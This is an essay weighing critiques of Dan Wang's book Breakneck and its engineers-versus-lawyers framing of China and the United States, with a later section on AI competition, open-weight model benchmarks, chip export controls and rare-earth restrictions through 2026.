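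A better defense of Wang's contrast is that engineers could shape China's ministries, provincial governments and state companies, whatever the Politburo's members studied. Another of Sine's charts shows that Chinese students are much more likely than Americans to study engineering, but nobody in this debate has counted the engineers in those institutions.

### Leninism or stage of development

Sine thinks Wang has mistaken a communist state for an engineering one, and that Leninism sets China apart, meaning rule by a disciplined party that claims the right to direct everything. In Smith's summary, engineers like to plan, but communists like it even more and will also tell people to study engineering.

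If so, one-party rule produced the engineering degrees as well as the coercion. Roell offers a small piece of evidence. A friend in China, the child of a well-known dissident, told her that ambitious people chose engineering because politics and history were too risky to study.

Leninism explains the one-child policy better than engineering does, since the party was already setting birth quotas under Mao. It explains the bridges less well, because Mao's China was at least as Leninist as Xi's, yet Hu notes that Deng inherited an economy with dismal infrastructure. The engineers Deng promoted may well have been part of what changed around 1980. Wang partly accepts Sine's point, since he grants that autocracy matters too.

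Smith prefers a simpler explanation, that China is at an earlier stage of development. A poor country lacks almost everything, so nearly any road or steel mill will pay off, and the order matters little. Its main problem is mobilizing resources. As it grows richer, the returns fall, and choosing the right projects becomes more important than starting them. Smith thinks people who understand rules, including lawyers, may be better at choosing. They might have noticed, for example, that Xi's industrial policy encourages every province to subsidize its own carmaker, which destroys the profits of the best carmakers.

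On this theory, China will become more lawyerly as it ages. Smith points out that manufacturing is already shrinking as a share of Chinese employment and output, and that social science graduates were replacing engineers in the Politburo until the pandemic. He suggests asking whether China is "America with different leaders" or "America 75 years ago". Wu agrees, and describes how Americans pushed railways west in the 1860s with land grants and brute force, and added legal protections later.

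This is the strongest of the rival explanations, because it accounts for change over time in both countries. But it doesn't explain why many poor countries that need railways as badly as China did have not managed to build them, or why France, Japan and Spain, which are also rich, build subways far more cheaply than New York does. Smith acknowledges this when he calls American litigiousness a highly suboptimal way of handling the transition.

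### What the lawyers are for

The Project Syndicate essay calls Wang's contrast "a false dichotomy, because law is a crucial feature of US capitalism". Wang would probably agree about the value of law. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he hopes that China will adopt "substantive legal protections for individuals", and his account of the internet crackdown shows what businesses suffer without the legal protections that allow American companies to sue the government. Hu recalls that after Jack Ma criticized regulators, the state cancelled what would have been one of the largest share offerings in history, and Ma disappeared from public view for months.

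Still, enforcing contracts affects an economy differently from hearing a neighbor's lawsuit against a housing block. The essay's point counts against anyone who wants less law in general, but Wang wants fewer ways to stop construction.

That aim connects him to *Abundance* (2025), in which the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that well-meant rules keep America from building. Smith has called *Breakneck* a companion volume to it, and Wang was on the program of a conference that Klein and Thompson headlined. The Sling quotes Wang describing the abundance movement's proposals as "excellent ideas that I hope are broadly adopted". Gyauch-Lewis is a progressive opponent of the movement, but she thinks Wang avoids its usual mistake. She argues that Klein and Thompson celebrate the transcontinental railroad without mentioning the killing and exploitation that went with it, while Wang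 keeps returning to the harm that comes with what China builds. Wang also criticizes financialization and corporate consolidation, and faults the American elite for ignoring unions that warned about factory closures.

Her main objection is that Wang says little about why America might need its lawyers. Procedure also obstructs corrupt or power-hungry governments, and she mentions the January 2021 attack on the Capitol and the attempted coups in Brazil and South Korea. Since Wang wants the Chinese to have legal protection against their state, it is surprising that he does not consider whether Americans could lose theirs.

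City Journal attacks from the other side, arguing that Wang, Klein and Thompson blame procedure to avoid blaming progressivism. Its example is the Biden administration's subsidies for chips and clean energy, which came with child-care requirements and bonuses for building in low-income areas. The review does not show that these conditions stopped any factory, but it is right that politicians added them on purpose, so better procedure would not have removed them.

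### Whether Wang plays down the costs

Wu makes the most serious charge, that Wang treats repression as an occasional excess of an otherwise admirable system. The book barely mentions mass surveillance or the camps in Xinjiang. After describing the one-child policy and zero-Covid, Wang goes back to urging Americans to learn from China, and wonders whether his parents would have been better off if they had stayed there. Wu thinks a hurried policymaker would remember the bridges and forget the rest. The Wire, an Indian news site, similarly calls the book's elegance an evasion of "politics, class, and state violence".

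The omissions are real, but Wu exaggerates the imbalance. Two of the seven chapters are mainly about social engineering, and much of another is about people who fled. Hu finds that Wang gives nearly equal attention to achievements and harms. Wu also says that Wang understates the danger of the "Industrial Party", a circle of nationalist bloggers who want industrial power whatever the consequences, but according to City Journal, Wang calls them modern fascists.

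Wu is more persuasive about how China builds so fast. Local officials win promotion through growth. They can assemble land quickly and borrow from state-backed lenders, and they face few lawsuits from the people they displace. Officials who fear punishment for bad news hide failures, so waste can go unnoticed until the debts come due. If Wu is right, the speed and the lack of rights have the same source, and the United States could not easily copy one without the other.

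Hu raises a related problem about Robert Moses, whom Wang partly defends. Moses finished projects on time and under budget, but he drove them through poor and largely Black neighborhoods. Hu says it would be nice to have had a Moses who "wasn't racist and liked taking the train", but thinks Wang never explains how to get one. The best available answer is the example of Europe and Japan, which Wang recommends. Wu points to Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries, and complains that a book about two superpowers gives them little attention.

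### The version that survives

Wang never claimed to have a grand theory, and in the book he says he wants to be "inventive and even playful with these terms". Duke considers this a way of avoiding criticism. The economist Jason Furman, recommending the book on Five Books, thinks the contrast is "simple without being simplistic" and makes many differences between the two countries easier to see. Stephen Grenville of Australia's Lowy Institute finds that the framing does not stand up to scrutiny, but he agrees with Wang that America can learn manufacturing from China and infrastructure from Europe, Japan and Singapore.

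The contrast fails if it is read literally, as a claim that the leaders' degrees explain how the two countries behave. Roosevelt's lawyers, Japan's bureaucrats and the Politburo of 2017 are all counterexamples. The evidence fits a narrower claim much better, that a great many people in the United States can use courts, reviews and permits to delay a project, while in China few people can stop the party, and its officials advance their careers by building.

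Sisson thinks the two systems developed as they did because of their governing philosophies, with the United States putting individual rights first and China seeing its citizens in the aggregate. She writes that Wang often notices this difference but never uses it to explain why China engineers and the United States litigates.

Which of these versions is right affects what Americans should do. Wang suggests that they remember their engineering heritage and bring a wider range of people into the elite, advice that City Journal finds tepid. Wu points out that some American states and cities already approve housing much faster than others, often because a builder who meets the written rules gets a permit automatically. Those places have similar lawyers to the rest of the country. Two American presidents, Herbert Hoover and Jimmy Carter, were also engineers, and the litigation that Wang complains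 about was spreading while Carter was in office in the late 1970s.

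## The technology claims after publication: AI, chips and Chinese industry (late 2025 to December 2026)

Most reviewers argued about engineers and lawyers. The economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote a blurb for *Breakneck*, instead asked Wang whether the things China does well are the ones that matter most. They recorded the conversation, *Dan Wang on What China and America Can Learn from Each Other* (2025), for Cowen's podcast at the end of October.

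### Cowen's challenge

Cowen began by asking what someone with a comfortable suburban life in Columbus, Ohio, is missing. Wang suggested better trains, quieter subways and an easier trip to Kennedy Airport. Cowen called these "relatively minor problems" and doubted that fixing them all would raise American output by more than 1 percent. Wang replied that the larger gain would be in quality of life.

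Cowen thinks health care matters more than subways, and that American health care is far ahead of China's, even allowing for the difference in income. He would be happy to see health care grow from about 17 percent of the American economy to 30 or 35 percent over the next 30 years. Wang objected that the best care goes to the rich, but accepted Cowen's reply that the major advances, such as statins and better heart surgery, reach most Americans.

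Cowen also used AI to answer Wang's complaint that American companies care too much about profit. He said the same companies were about to spend trillions of dollars on data centers that might never pay off, and that this put the United States "way ahead of China" in the most important area. Wang agreed the construction was impressive, but said data centers need electricity. By his figures, China would install about 300 gigawatts of solar power in 2025, compared with 30 in the United States, and had 33 nuclear power stations under construction, compared with none in the United States. Cowen thought allies with plenty of energy, such as Saudi Arabia, could help, but Wang was less sure the alliances would survive Donald Trump.

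Grenville sums up Cowen's position as "America's lead in AI will be decisive", and describes his vision of an economy built on health, entertainment, finance and education. Cowen was more cautious on the podcast. When Wang raised the idea that AI might be the last technology anyone needs, Cowen said that "we need plenty more technology". But his argument holds only if America's lead in AI is worth more than China's lead in manufacturing. Many people in Silicon Valley hold a stronger view, and Wang answered them in his next annual letter.

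### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

In his *2025 letter*, published in January 2026, Wang wrote that Silicon Valley's views on AI made more sense to him once he learned the term *decisive strategic advantage*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in 2014 for a technological lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". A superintelligent AI might give its owner such an advantage by finding cyberattacks that cripple an enemy's military command, or by improving itself so quickly that nobody can close its owner's scientific lead.

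Wang thinks this idea helps explain the American chip controls of 2022. If such an advantage is within reach, a country should do almost anything to gain it first and hold its rival back. By that reasoning, it hardly matters that the controls push Chinese companies to invent substitutes, because "the competition will be won in years, not decades".

He does not spell out the other half of the argument, but it follows from the book's case against the controls. If the contest lasts for decades, Chinese companies have time to develop good substitutes, American companies lose customers, and the controls may backfire. Much of the dispute over export controls is therefore about how long the contest will last. A middle possibility is that the controls give the United States a few years of useful but not decisive advantage.

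Wang expects a long contest. He argues that Chinese labs are close enough to follow soon after any American breakthrough, so the United States would probably lose its monopoly on superintelligence, as it did with the atomic bomb. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and did not bring world domination, which supports his view. The comparison is weaker if AI can design better AI, as the people Wang disagrees with expect, because nuclear weapons could not improve themselves.

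He also doubts that the United States can keep its advantage in talent, because many leading researchers earned degrees in China and might go home, as the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen did after the United States deported him in the 1950s. But Wang's own footnote cites work by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment showing that only 10 percent of top AI researchers left the United States between 2019 and 2025.

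Wang's other complaint is that people who expect superintelligence very soon lose interest in any problem that will take five or ten years. At a party in San Francisco, someone told him not to worry about the future of manufacturing because AI would solve it. He would rather the United States try to "win the AI future" by building more power plants, reviving its factories, and working out how companies and workers can use AI.

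On this last point, Wang thinks China may do better. Beijing has set targets for using AI throughout society, and Chinese companies are more interested in putting it into robots and production lines than in building superintelligence. He suggests that Americans may use AI to produce more slide decks and lawsuits, while China could use it to make more drones and munitions. This is a reasonable guess given how the two economies differ, but he offers no figures on how much either country has gained from AI, and he warns against taking Beijing's numerical targets literally. It is too early to say whether he is right.

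### Electricity and factories

Wang writes that China had a third of America's generating capacity in 2000 and more than two and a half times as much in 2024. He gives no source beyond a chart that he says everyone has seen. The 2024 ratio is about right, but it somewhat overstates China's advantage because a growing share of its capacity is solar panels, which produce power for only part of the day. Wang also says that American capacity has barely grown since 2000, but it has grown by roughly half. His claim is closer to the truth for the amount of electricity generated.

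China clearly builds power plants much faster than the United States, and Wang was right to press Cowen on it, but this may not decide which country leads in AI. Wang says China might pull ahead "when compute is no longer the main bottleneck", which implies that chips matter more than electricity for now. American companies still had the best models in December 2026, so power shortages had not yet put them behind.

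For his figures on factories, Wang writes that a worker at Tesla's plant in China makes an average of 47 vehicles a year and a worker at its plant in California makes 20. His footnote credits the calculation to the investor Weijian Shan, who counted a million vehicles and 20,000 workers in Shanghai in 2024, and 464,000 vehicles and 22,000 workers in California. Those numbers work out to 50 and 21, but either way the Chinese plant makes more than twice as many vehicles per worker.

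Since both plants belong to Tesla, the gap is hard to blame on bad American management. Wang attributes much of it to automation, and notes that China regularly installs as many robots as the rest of the world combined. Some of it may also come from differences in suppliers and models. A plant that buys more of its parts from nearby suppliers needs fewer workers per car, and the California plant also made Tesla's older and more expensive models. Good local suppliers are part of Wang's point, but they mean the figures reflect the surrounding industry as well as the workers.

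Wang concedes that China is substantially behind in semiconductors and aviation but claims that it leads in almost everything else. The second claim is too strong even on his own evidence, since he says in the same letter that American reasoning models are more sophisticated than Chinese ones and that China's greater successes in biotechnology may be years away.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

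Wang wrote that on AI, China was "behind the US, but not by years". Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, tested a similar claim on December 3. China's best-known models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters. For each major open-weight release, Raschka found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

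| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

The best Chinese open-weight model in December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led the index with 368. Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days only because a month had passed since its release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China led the United States by about three months in open-weight models.

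Other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* gives the largest estimate. Using 17 benchmarks, it finds that open models trail by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not.

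All of these estimates are under a year, so Wang's claim has held up. His August 2025 estimate with Arthur Kroeber of six months at most looks right on public tests but too generous to China on private ones. All the comparisons leave out models that the labs have not released. As Raschka notes, the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a lab that thought it was close to a decisive advantage might well withhold its best model.

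Being a few months behind also matters less for some purposes than others. Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the closed leader on another Artificial Analysis index, at 60 percent of the price. Many businesses would accept that tradeoff, which supports Wang's emphasis on widespread use. But according to Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models "in a state of perpetual catch-up". In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects open models to take over more repetitive work, but thinks closed labs may pull ahead in one area by training directly on feedback from their users. He thinks it is too simple to say that China is sure to catch up.

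### AI that speeds up AI research

A steady lag is less reassuring for Wang's side if AI can speed up AI research, as believers in a decisive advantage expect. If the leaders started to improve twice as fast, a follower that stayed three months behind would end up twice as far behind in ability. Chip controls would also matter more, because running many AI systems as researchers takes a lot of chips.

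Chinese labs can use AI in their research too, and the scores do not yet show them falling further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag at release of the five models in the table. But the scores cover only publicly available models, and such a speed-up would probably appear first inside the labs.

Nobody yet knows whether Wang is right to doubt a decisive advantage, and by his own reasoning the case for export controls depends on the answer.

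### Washington changes its mind about chips

The controls became looser and then tighter during 2026. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation older than the company's latest, Blackwell. The US government began to consider applications case by case in January 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

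Blackwell chips stayed under stricter rules. At the end of May, the Commerce Department confirmed that sellers need a license to supply them to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is in another country. For 18 months, Chinese firms may have been able to buy the chips abroad without a license, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), although Trump officials disputed that the loophole had ever existed.

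Wang wrote in his letter that Trump's generosity with chips was another reason to doubt that data centers would remain an American advantage. That argument weakened somewhat in November, when Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter that ended on October 25. According to Reuters, Kress did not say why the shipments had stopped or whether the halt was permanent.

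Two days later, on November 19, a new rule took effect that goes after rented computing power. Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them, by renting time in a data center in, say, Malaysia. The Commerce Department wants to ensure that they cannot get around the controls "through remote computing arrangements", in words quoted by CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main changes:

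- **Rented computing:** exporters need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center providing more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H200 chips.
- **Existing customers:** data centers already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license.
- **More countries:** most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license as well.
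- **Model weights:** the rule formally removes most of a Biden-era regulation, including its controls on exporting the trained parameters of AI models.

So the United States now restricts access to chips more tightly than it did in the summer, but it no longer plans to license exports of the models themselves.

### Have the controls backfired?

Beijing has been limiting American chips too. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the first deliveries were reaching ByteDance and Tencent. Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside mainland China. By then, Chinese-made chips had taken much of the home market.

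Wang predicted this, but it is weaker evidence for his argument than it seems. Chinese chips sell well in China partly because Washington and Beijing both restrict foreign ones, so sales are a poor measure of quality. Big Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's H200s even though Nvidia had a newer generation. If the domestic chips were as good, Beijing would hardly need to ration foreign ones, and Washington would have less reason to worry about rented computing in Southeast Asia.

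The strength of Chinese AI does not settle the question either, because companies that could buy or rent American chips may have relied on them for some of their progress. A three-month lag therefore does not show how well they could do with Chinese chips alone. Wang's concession about semiconductors still stands. His larger claim, that the controls will help China in the end, depends on what Chinese chipmakers achieve over many years, so one year of sales cannot confirm or refute it.

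### Rare earths and China's own controls

While Washington was restricting chips, Beijing showed that it could restrict raw materials. China dominates the production of rare earths, metals used in the powerful magnets inside motors, missiles and many other products. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licenses for several rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Supplies soon ran short in several countries.

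Wang thinks this is why Trump so quickly withdrew tariffs of about 150 percent. Alarm in the financial markets and among American importers probably played a part too, but the shortage gave Washington a strong reason to settle. Wang is more struck by Beijing's restraint. China also has a near-monopoly in batteries, many electronic products and the active ingredients of many medicines, and he asks how long a government could hold out if China stopped supplying heart drugs to the elderly.

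This is his best reply to Cowen. A country can live well on services as long as its suppliers keep selling to it, and Grenville cites the rare-earth embargo to show why Wang considers the loss of manufacturing too dangerous. Events have supported Wang more clearly on this point than on AI. Trump's tariffs did little to fix the problem. By Wang's count, the United States lost about 65,000 manufacturing jobs between April 2025, when the tariffs were introduced, and the end of the year.

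But Wang's argument about chips also applies to rare earths. If American controls encourage Chinese companies to replace American technology, Chinese controls should encourage other countries to open mines and magnet factories. This may be why Beijing has shown restraint, since restricting exports too often would give its customers a reason to find other suppliers.
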